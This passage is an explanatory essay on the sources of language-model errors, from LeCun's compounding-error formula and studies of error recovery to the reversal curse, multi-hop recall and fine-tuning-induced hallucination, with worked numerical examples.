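Yann LeCun makes the related complaint that language models know little of the reality behind their words. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from text. But four-year-olds generally can't name the capital of Australia, so the comparison bears much more on common sense about physical objects than on the kind of fact that people look up. In a debate that The Decoder reported, LeCun called language models a dead end on the way to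 human-like intelligence, while Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, defended the potential of the current architecture.

### The formula for compounding errors

LeCun's more famous argument needs no theory of meaning. Because language models build on their own earlier tokens, researchers call them autoregressive. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. LeCun's slides give the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct as

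$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

They conclude that autoregressive models "cannot be made factual" and that this is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land reports that LeCun presented the formula again in September 2025, on a slide that mentioned the assumption of independent errors. According to NYU (2026), he warned in The New York Times in January 2026 that the industry was heading towards a "dead end".

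If one token in a thousand is wrong ($e = 0.001$), the formula gives a 1,000-token answer a 37% chance of being correct and a 10,000-token answer about a 0.005% chance. For a 10,000-token answer to have a 99% chance, the model would need an error rate of about one in a million.

The algebra is correct, and part of it holds under much weaker assumptions than LeCun's. Let $e_i$ be the probability that token $i$ is wrong, given that all the tokens before it were right. The chance of a text with no errors is then exactly

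$$(1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n)$$

whether or not the errors are independent. Exponential decay comes from assuming that every $e_i$ equals the same $e$. If the rate instead started at 0.001 and halved after every thousand tokens, the chance of an error-free text would never fall below about 13.5%, however long the text became.

The error rate may plausibly vary between tokens. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite studies in which only about 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context, while the rest became easier to predict as the text went on. They argue that the exponent should be the number of these key tokens, not the length of the text. But concentrating the same number of errors on fewer tokens barely changes the chance that the whole text is correct. If the average error rate is still 0.001 but all the errors fall on one token in ten, each key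 token goes wrong 1% of the time, and a text of 1,000 tokens has 100 of them. Its chance of being correct is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, about the same as if the errors were spread evenly. The argument works only if the number of key tokens stops growing at some point, which Arbuzov and colleagues think happens in some tasks, or if models make fewer errors overall.

The other assumption is that a model never recovers from a mistake. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes replacing it with a model that has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a text that is on track goes off with probability $e$, and a text that is off track returns with probability $r$. In the long run, departures and returns must balance. If $\pi$ is the share of time on track, then $\pi e = (1-\pi) r$, which gives

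$$\pi = \frac{r}{r+e}$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $r = 0.05$, this is 0.05/0.051, or about 98%. The text goes off track about once in a thousand steps and takes 20 steps on average to get back. The table gives the chance of being on track after a given number of steps, with $e$ fixed at 0.001.

| Steps | No recovery | $r = 0.001$ | $r = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.9% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 56.8% | 98.0% |
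| 10,000 | 0.005% | 50.0% | 98.0% |

Even if the recovery rate is only as high as the error rate, the chance of being on track at the end levels off at 50% instead of falling to zero. However, the chance of never making a mistake still falls as in the column without recovery. This hardly matters for a calculation, because a mistake that the model corrects does not affect the final answer. In a biography, each false sentence that the model leaves uncorrected is an error, even if every later sentence is true.

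Miranda has not yet published measurements, but suggests comparing models that work with a verifier, a program that rejects invalid steps, with models that work without one. AI has already written long computer-checked proofs, which shows that accuracy doesn't have to fall as a proof gets longer if something catches the mistakes.

### Error rates in long tasks

Several groups have measured whether the error rate stays constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task in which errors could hardly come from missing knowledge or bad planning. The prompt assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each word in a list of common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models tested got the first step right almost every time. Yet when answering without written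 reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the best of them, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on, so LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant error rate, was too optimistic here. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen proportion of mistakes, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at that turn. The more mistakes the earlier answers contained, the more new ones the models made, and larger models were no less prone to this. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning. One would expect it from a text predictor, because a document full of wrong sums probably continues with another.

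Qwen3 models that wrote a reasoning trace before each answer, however, stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue patterns in the preceding text. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the traces didn't refer to the earlier answers. Supporting this explanation, deleting the history also reduced the effect of earlier errors in models without reasoning.

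Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words a model could add up within one turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not manage more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If we apply LeCun's formula to GPT-5's result, counting steps instead of tokens, its error rate is about one in 10,000 steps. The formula can also support optimism, because raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing from 69 to 693. Sinha and colleagues note that sums can in theory be computed in parallel, so their task may overstate the ability of models that would struggle with a long chain of dependent steps.

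Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, found a steeper decline, and some of their models were reasoning models. They asked five models, among them GPT-5 and Grok 4, to carry out repetitive tasks without tools. One was to replace each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, another to add long numbers, and a third to multiply strings of operators from quantum mechanics. Independent errors would give an exponential curve. Hou and colleagues rejected this for all 19 combinations of model and task that they plotted. Accuracy stayed near 100% for short strings and then collapsed, at lengths ranging from 7 to 344 positions. One formula that fits is

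$$P(\text{correct}) = \exp\left(-\beta_0 N \alpha^{N-1}\right)$$

where $N$ is the length of the task, $\beta_0$ the basic error rate, and $\alpha$ the factor by which the error rate grows with each added position. With $\alpha = 1$ it reduces to exponential decay. Take the invented values $\beta_0 = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 1.02$. The chance of a correct answer is 98.8% at 10 positions, 49% at 100 and 0.003% at 200, whereas independent errors would still leave 82% at 200. Hou and colleagues fitted other curves about equally well and leave the cause open. Their formula depends on the length of the whole task, so it doesn't show that early mistakes cause later ones. A model might also do worse on a long string from its very first letter.

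The arithmetic results that LeCun's slides cite in support of the formula do not fit it either. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that accuracy in that work was 59% for three-digit numbers and 4% for four-digit numbers. No constant error rate per step can produce both, because a four-digit problem would have to take about six times as many steps as a three-digit one. The same paper reviews a test of reading long documents, in which most models did well up to 4,000 tokens when a question depended on a single fact. Having to combine more facts lowered accuracy, and the number of facts is a different quantity from the $n$ in the formula.

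These findings suggest a worse outlook for long, repetitive work than the independence assumption does, but they show little about recovery from errors, because Hou's tasks required every position of the final answer to be right and Sinha's measure of an unbroken record gave no credit for corrections. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026), a restatement of LeCun's argument, holds that recovery requires a different kind of system, and recommends architectures that keep a compact internal state and correct it with feedback from the environment. But a language model can receive feedback too. When it works as an agent in a browser or another program, the result of each action becomes part of its next input.

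In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Duan, Jia and colleagues identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 records of agents at work. In one case, an agent looking for flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the problem one step later and returned to the airline's site three steps after that. Agents corrected 725 of the errors (52%) without outside help. They typically needed two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, though one recovery took 78. On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 66%. According to *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, later corrected only 19% of the steps in which it had made an error.

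The assumption that models never recover is false, but the two-state model overstates recovery because it gives every error the same chance of correction. Suppose that half of all errors disappear within a few steps and the other half are permanent. The chance of avoiding a permanent error for $n$ steps is then $(1-e/2)^n$. At $e = 0.001$ this is 61% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 10,000. These figures are better than LeCun's, but the chance still falls exponentially. Duan and colleagues couldn't determine how many errors are permanent, because some agents might have recovered after their records ended. They found that agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, but only 18% of those in which they corrected only some. Part of this gap may be because the tasks in which agents corrected every error were easier.

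Compounding errors do little to explain why a model gets a short factual question wrong. The answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is a few tokens long, and at $e = 0.001$, compounding over three tokens still leaves a 99.7% chance of a correct answer. Compounding matters more in a long biography or a long chain of reasoning. Even there, a wrong birthday does not make the next date wrong in the way that a wrong subtotal makes the total wrong, although self-conditioning may make further mistakes more likely. Recovery is probably harder for facts than for agent tasks, because a closed-book model gets no feedback when it writes down a false date, whereas an agent that types into the wrong box can see the result on the screen.

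### A graph that exposes a fault in training

The compounding argument assumes that training has produced a good predictor that makes occasional errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, question this by distinguishing two processes that are often both called next-token prediction. A model builds on its own earlier tokens when it generates text, but on the correct ones during training, a method called teacher forcing. If errors arise only in generation, a program that detects them and backtracks might still extract a good plan from the model. Such a program has no good plan to extract if training never taught the model to choose the right next token.

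To show that this can happen, Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a puzzle called the path-star task. A path-star graph has a central node with several arms, each a simple chain of nodes. The prompt lists all the connections in random order and names the start, which is always the centre, and a goal at the end of one arm. The model has to write out the path from start to goal. Here is a small invented case with two arms:

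- The connections are 9→4, 7→5, 2→9, 1→8, 7→2 and 5→1.
- The start is 7 and the goal is 4.
- The correct answer is 7, 2, 9, 4.

The only hard step is the one from 7, which could go to 2 or 5. Nothing about those two nodes shows which one leads to 4. The path is easy to find by working backwards from 4, because only 9 connects to 4, only 2 connects to 9, and only 7 connects to 2.

Teacher forcing lets the model avoid learning this. When it has to predict 9, the correct 2 is already in its input, so it only needs to find the connection that begins with 2. The same look-up then gives 4. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, its loss on every step but the first is close to zero, so those steps provide almost no further training signal.

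That leaves the first step as the only source of information about the backward search, and it provides little. The search consists of several look-ups in a row, and if any of them is wrong, the result is no better than a guess. A model that has learned most of the search therefore does no better than one that has learned none of it. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five look-ups, training would have to find one combination in 100,000, with no sign of getting closer.

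Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed this in experiments. They trained transformers, the usual architecture for language models, and Mamba, a model of a different design, on 200,000 graphs of the same shape with different labels. The models learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly, but on new graphs with $d$ arms they found the right path only about one time in $d$, the rate expected from guessing the first step. More training data from the same source would not remove the cheat. To confirm that the models were using it, the researchers gave them a random first step. The models nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

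Two changes to the training supported the diagnosis. The first had the models write the path backwards, from goal to start. They did far better, and even small models trained from scratch could solve the task. This is still next-token prediction, so the failure depends on the order in which the text presents the solution. The second change replaced the correct earlier steps with meaningless tokens, so the models had to predict the whole path from the prompt. They solved some of the easier graphs this way, but on most graphs they couldn't even fit the training data.

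Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the broader lesson. Small transformers did fail at the original task, even on graphs with only nine nodes, but Frydenlund found that minor changes make it learnable with ordinary next-token training. One is to hide some of the earlier steps during training, or replace them with random nodes. If the model has to predict 9 without seeing the 2, it has to work back from 4, which is part of the search it needs for the first step. This result supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's view that fully correct prefixes do harm. Another change is harder to reconcile with their view. It keeps the correct prefixes and only ensures that the prompt lists each arm's connections in order from the centre outwards, mixed in with those of the other arms. The models could then learn some of the graphs. Frydenlund concludes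 that the task is hard mainly because it contains no smaller problems for the model to learn from, and that the cheat is not the only cause. None of the fixes worked well as the graphs grew.

Other researchers changed what the model has to predict. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict several future tokens at each position. These models consistently did better than ordinary ones at finding paths, at a number puzzle called Countdown and at logical satisfiability problems. They also proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, this training leads to the backward solution, in which the model first attends to the goal and then traces the path back to the start. However, in tests for *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), multi-token methods failed on some path-star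 graphs and got worse at predicting the next token. That paper's method trains a model to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and it solved close to 100% of the graphs of every shape tested.

All of these experiments put the graph in the prompt, so they test search rather than memory (models that have memorised a graph in their weights behave differently). The closest parallel among factual questions is a multi-hop question that a model must answer immediately. If the question is which country a novelist's mother was born in, the first word of the answer depends on the whole chain of facts, just as the first step of the path depends on the rest of the path. A reasoning model can write the chain down before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that writing out the steps makes a difference, and say their result is consistent with proofs that next-token prediction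 can learn difficult tasks from text that includes the intermediate steps, because their training data gave the model no such steps before the one it had to predict.

### What models can learn from written-out steps

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) gives one of these proofs for linear predictors, which are much simpler than transformers. A linear predictor multiplies each part of the input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and chooses the token with the highest total. Malach proved that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of training texts from which such a predictor can learn to approximate it.

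A linear predictor can't even compute "exclusive or" in a single step. This function of two bits $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. No choice of weights and threshold gets all four cases right. But if the predictor may first write an intermediate token $z$, two linear steps are enough:

$$z = 1 \text{ if } x_1 + x_2 \ge 2, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$y = 1 \text{ if } x_1 + x_2 - 2z \ge 1, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

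When both bits are 1, $z$ is 1 and cancels them out, so the answer $y$ is 0. The general proof similarly breaks any efficient calculation into a reasonable number of threshold operations, and the model writes each result as a token. Learning is feasible because the training text includes every intermediate result, so each position is a simple problem with a known answer.

The theorem also covers compounding errors. To keep the chance of any mistake in $T$ steps below $\varepsilon$, it requires an error rate of at most $\varepsilon/T$ at each step. For 10,000 steps and a 1% chance of failure, that rate is one in a million, as in the earlier example. For these simple models, the amount of data needed to reach such a rate grows only polynomially with $T$. This result assumes that the training texts follow a rule the model can represent exactly, which is not true of ordinary prose.

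Malach trained a small network to multiply four-digit numbers, using texts that spelled out the whole procedure. The network had no attention mechanism, the component that lets transformers relate distant words. It got 96.9% of new problems exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3% for GPT-4, which had no such specialised training.

The result depends on training texts that record every step of a calculation, which Malach acknowledges may be expensive or impossible to obtain. The theorem shows that a suitable set of texts exists, not that the web is one. It is also about calculation, not about recalling facts. But it does rule out the claim that next-token prediction is inherently too weak for reasoning.

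People often leave out their working, so full solutions can be rare in training texts. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, using a parity problem. The input is a row of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. A share $p$ of the training texts show each intermediate product as the numbers are multiplied one at a time, and the rest give only the answer. Neural networks learn easily from the long texts, but when the row has many numbers they learn practically nothing from the short ones. The trained model therefore writes a long, correct solution with probability $p$ and otherwise guesses.

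If a model always picks the most probable token, its output may never reflect what it has learned. A long solution starts by copying the first number. A short answer, which is effectively random to the model, equals that number half the time. After the first number, continuing the solution therefore has probability $p$ and stopping has probability $(1-p)/2$, so the model stops whenever $p$ is below 1/3. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that this happens in a simplified linear model, and found the same threshold in transformers. With 50 inputs and $p = 0.25$, a transformer still performed at chance after about ten million training examples.

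Reinforcement learning solved the problem quickly. In its simplest version, the model writes many answers, a grader keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those by ordinary next-token prediction. The grader keeps all of the long answers but only half of the short ones, so the odds of a long answer double in each round. Starting from $p = 0.05$, the share of long answers rises to 9.5%, 17%, 30% and 46%. After the fourth round it is above one third, and a model that always picks the most probable token now writes full solutions and gets them right. Answers also become longer during reinforcement learning because longer ones are right more often.

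Tsilivis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on school mathematics problems, where only 5% of the examples included working. After next-token training alone, the model was less accurate than one trained with the working for every problem, but reinforcement learning soon raised its accuracy to the same level. The model then began producing solutions unlike those in the training examples, which the researchers think drew on its original pretraining.

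The one clear failure occurred when only a tenth of the examples showed how to multiply seven-digit numbers step by step. The model never learned the procedure, so reinforcement learning had no correct solutions to amplify. Reinforcement learning can likewise improve reasoning about facts only if the model already reasons correctly some of the time. A model may sometimes write out a correct chain of reasoning about whether Australia's capital lies north or south of Sydney, and a grader can then reward it. No chain of reasoning leads to an unrecorded birthday, so a grader could reward only lucky guesses.

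## Experiments that train models on chosen facts

When a released model gets a fact wrong, outsiders usually cannot tell whether its training texts omitted the fact, stated it once, or stated it often but in a form that was hard to learn from. Some researchers therefore invent people, write texts about them and train models on those texts. The researchers then know everything the training texts contain about each person, and can ask about it in ways that don't appear in the texts.

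### Memorised biographies that models could not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of 100,000 people. Each biography had six sentences giving, in order, the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on these biographies, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of texts) with questions and answers about half of the people. They tested it with the same questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the original training data.

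The model had memorised the biographies. Given the text up to a fact, it predicted the first token of that fact correctly more than 99% of the time. But it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, and even there it got only a third right. A model more than five times as large, which had read each biography 1,350 times, failed as well. Changing the training texts helped far more:

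| What the model read about each person | Test questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in the usual order | 9.7% |
| One biography, sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five biographies in different words, usual order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and random orders | 96.6% |
| One biography in the usual order, with the questions about other people mixed in from the start | 86.6% |

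When the order is fixed, a person's employer always follows the same date, city, university and subject. The model can predict the employer from that whole sequence without linking the employer to the name, so it can't answer a question that contains only the name. Varied orders remove this shortcut, because the employer sometimes comes straight after the name. To check this explanation, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the employer from the model's internal state just after the name. The classifiers succeeded about 2% of the time when the model had been trained on fixed-order texts and nearly always when it had been trained on varied ones.

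The objective and architecture were the same in every row of the table, so the data caused this failure of recall. Real training texts are more varied, at least about famous people. That variety may also help with obscure people, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that including varied biographies of some people raised accuracy on others who had only one biography each.

### Facts learned in one direction

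Varied wording does not help if the name always comes before the fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. For 30 celebrities the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of…", and for another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. A third group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible.

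When the question followed the training order, the model answered correctly for 50.0% of the name-first facts and 96.7% of the description-first facts. When the question reversed that order, it answered correctly for 0.0% and 0.1%. Given a description, it assigned the right name no more probability than a random one. Enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples did not help. Models could easily reverse a fact stated in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference.

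The formula for the loss suggests why. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A. The reversed question asks for the probability of A after B, which the loss for that sentence does not contain. Bayes' rule relates the two:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A)\,P(B \mid A)}{\sum_{A'} P(A')\,P(B \mid A')}$$

The sum runs over all the names. In principle, a user could find the composer of a piece by giving the model each name in turn and noting which one makes the description most probable. The model therefore has the information, but training on the forward sentence does not teach it to do this calculation in one step.

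*Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out that the training objective favors neither direction of text, and cites experiments in which models learned fully reversed text as well as ordinary text. Any preference for one direction comes from the order of words in the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names in their usual order. These models did far better on reversed questions than ordinarily trained models that used the same amount of computing. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even training on the whole internet would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in both orders.

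In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies and asked them to name a person from up to six details. Accuracy was close to zero even with five varied biographies per person, and rose only when the training texts gave some details before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period" and attributed the failure to left-to-right training.

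Later experiments varied the training objective. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared three training methods. The first was ordinary next-token prediction. The second was masked language modelling, in which a model fills in a blank using the words on both sides. The third, masked fine-tuning, puts a copy of the sentence with a blank before the full sentence, as in "[blank] is B. A is B", and trains a model to predict the full sentence token by token.

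The models trained on most facts in both directions and on the rest in only one. In the simplest dataset, which had 1,000 entities and 20 relations, they trained on 39,800 sequences and were tested on the 200 reversed facts that had been held back.

| Held-back facts about | Next-token prediction | Masked fine-tuning | Masked language modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | near 0% | 99.5% | 100% |
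| Nonsense words in English sentences | near 0% | 16.7% | 60.2% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 45.0% | 86.4% |

The last two columns do not isolate the effect of the objective, because the models also differ in the lower two rows. Masked language modelling used BERT, with 340 million parameters, and masked fine-tuning used Gemma 3, with 4 billion. In a more informative test, Coda-Forno and colleagues never put the blank in A's place, and accuracy fell to 0% in all three datasets. To answer the reversed question, these models needed practice at producing A when B was already in view. Masked fine-tuning provides that practice while still using next-token prediction, on rearranged text. Measurements of the models' internal states also suggested that both methods store the reversed fact as a second entry rather than merging the two directions into one.

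Results with BERT also need careful interpretation, because BERT-like models did badly on the forward questions in the biography experiments. Allen-Zhu and Li found that these models could extract a fact only if the answer was a single word or several independent words, such as a month, day and year.

The reversal curse also depends on the model's architecture. Masked diffusion models, which write text by starting with blanks and filling them in over several rounds, in any order, are much less prone to it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that practice at filling blanks doesn't fully explain this. When "A is B" becomes "[blank] is B" in training, the model learns to recover A from a B on its right, but the reversed question, "B is [blank]", has B on the left.

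They filled this gap by analysing a model with a single layer. There, the word B at position $j$ adds

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

to the score of A at a blank in position $i$. The number $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly B suggests A and does not depend on where either stands. The weight $\alpha_{i,j}$, which does depend on position, determines how much attention the blank pays to B. Training on "[blank] is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$, and "B is [blank]" then uses the same number. In an ordinary one-layer model, by contrast, training on "A is B" strengthens only the link from A to B. Jeon and colleagues found patterns consistent with their account in two large diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream.

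Ordinary models can also improve at reversing facts without a new training objective or reversed sentences. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 invented couples. When trained only on sentences such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the model never correctly named the wife of a given husband. When they added sentences that give no new information, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", accuracy rose to about 50%. Adding simpler sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work.

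This result contradicts Allen-Zhu and Li's unqualified claim, though perhaps by less than it seems. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" already states the reversed fact, but describes Bob instead of naming him, so the model only has to connect the description with the name. The method is also fragile. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a one-token number but 10% when names had three tokens, and the models were prone to a shortcut of answering that Bob's wife is Bob.

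Next-token prediction therefore produces the reversal curse when a fact appears in only one order. Changing only the training text can reduce the effect, so neither the objective nor the architecture makes it inevitable.

### Working with a fact the model can recall

In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether models could do more with a fact than repeat it. They took a model trained on the varied biographies, which could recall nearly every birth date, and fine-tuned it to say whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. The task requires sorting just twelve months into two groups, but after 10,000 examples the model's direct answers were right only 75.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

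A model that learned from examples with and without the month written out, and wrote the month down before answering, got 94.2%. Most of its remaining errors came from recalling the wrong month. It wrote the right one 91.0% of the time, and if it always used that correctly and guessed otherwise, it would score

$$0.910 + 0.090 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 95.5\%$$

which is close to the result.

Models did worse when they had to compare facts. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100 university subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked models which of two people had studied the luckier subject. With 50,000 people in the training set, models that answered directly were right 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance, while models that first wrote down both subjects were right 99.6% of the time. In a larger experiment, direct answers stayed near chance even with 2.5 million examples. Training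 with written steps did not help models much when they then had to answer without them.

The objective was the same with and without the steps, so this failure came from having to answer without writing them. A simpler case in the same work shows why writing helps. Some models could give a full birth date such as "October 2, 1996" but often failed when asked only for the year. The year always followed the month and day in the training texts, and the models had to write those before they could give the year. Training on more varied biographies largely removed some of these failures to recall part of a fact, but not the difficulty with comparisons.

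### Combining two facts learned separately

A multi-hop question requires looking up a second fact. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 693 pairs of invented facts. Each pair gave the name of a person's spouse and the city where that spouse was born. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both directly and step by step. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

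The models recalled the separate facts almost perfectly, and they answered the combined questions well when they first wrote down the spouse's name. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether the model failed because its layers stored the facts in the wrong order. A transformer processes a question through a stack of layers, so it cannot use the spouse's name to look up a city if the city is stored in an earlier layer than the marriage. They forced Llama to store the marriages in the lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, but the accuracy of its direct answers stayed near chance. This was not entirely surprising, because if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would already have been in a workable order, and order alone could not explain a total failure.

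Llama directly answered some questions that required combining two facts when both had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one it had learned in pretraining. After reading that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 such datasets, it recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but answered only about 20% of the combined questions. That is roughly a third of the 65% it would have scored if it had combined every pair of facts it could recall.

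Balesni and colleagues suspect that the difficulty lies in how models represent the linking item. A model learns to produce "Hay" as output when it is trained on the fact that Russ's spouse is Hay, but it receives "Hay" as input when it learns where Hay was born. A representation that suits one role may not suit the other. Writing the name down would help because the model's output then becomes part of its input. They leave open why models combine a real fact with an invented one better than they combine two invented ones. Their result still shows that models trained this way can sometimes combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps.

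### A graph memorised in the weights

The strongest evidence against that claim comes from an experiment in which models memorised a graph. Models failed to learn the path-star task when the prompt described the graph, even when the graph was small. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to memorise one large path-star graph. The training data gave each connection as a separate fact, in both directions, along with the full paths to most of the end nodes. At test time, the prompt contained only an end node whose full path was not in the training data, and the model had to write the path from the centre to that node.

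Transformers and Mamba models learned to do this with ordinary next-token prediction. The first step was again the hard part. To isolate it, Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models only on the separate connections and on the first step for 75% of the arms. The models then chose the first step for the remaining arms with as much as 100% accuracy in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. A graph of 10,000 nodes with ten nodes per arm has about 1,000 arms, so a random guess would be right about 0.1% of the time.

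A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the embeddings of nodes on the same arm of the graph had moved close together, so the model could choose the first step with a single comparison. If it had stored each connection as an entry in a look-up table instead, it would have had to chain as many as ten look-ups before writing the first step, and models failed to learn that search when the graph was in the prompt.

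Take an invented case with two numbers per node. The end node of arm 1 is at (0.9, 0.1), and the possible first steps are at (0.95, 0.05) on arm 1 and (0.1, 0.9) on arm 2. Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results measures how closely two nodes are aligned:

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$$

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

The first node is the better match, so the model takes arm 1 without tracing the path.

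The embeddings formed these groups even when the researchers trained only on single connections, without any paths. After a little further training on first steps, such a model did well on unseen arms. Learning to predict local facts had thus given the model information about nodes that never appeared together in its training data. Defenders of prediction hoped for this kind of result when they argued that a good map lowers the loss. In this case, however, a look-up table would have fitted the data equally well, and the models could learn one in fewer steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the grouping to a tendency in how gradient descent fits such data, but have explained it only for much simpler models.

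It is unclear why ten steps worked here when two failed for Balesni and colleagues. Every connection in the graph is of the same kind, whereas Balesni and colleagues combined different relations, such as marriages and birthplaces. The models here also learned the graph from scratch, and had extra meaningless tokens that gave them more computation before they answered. For the larger graphs, training had to include connections in both directions, so the reversal curse still applied.

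Geometric storage can also make factual recall less reliable. Two nodes with similar embeddings can seem connected when they are not, whereas a look-up table returns exactly the connections it contains. Noroozizadeh and colleagues warn that a geometric memory may produce false associations.

### Adding new facts to a trained model

The experiments so far tested what a model can do with facts it has just learned. Learning new facts may also damage what it had learned before. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on closed-book questions. They first checked which questions the model could already answer correctly, then varied the share of fine-tuning questions that it couldn't.

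The model learned the new facts more slowly than it learned to answer questions whose answers it already knew. Its mistakes on facts from pretraining increased roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it learned. Stopping training early avoided most of this increase, because by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

There are two main explanations. One is that a model rewarded for giving answers it has no basis for may learn to do so elsewhere. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding consistent with this, that fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples from their training. The other explanation is that new facts interfere with existing knowledge. The same paper describes evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

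Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, describe the hallucinations as a by-product of the model losing older knowledge during fine-tuning. They propose self-distillation, which also trains the model to keep its outputs close to its earlier ones. If they are right, teaching the model to say "I don't know" would not be enough, because it would still have lost facts that it used to recall.

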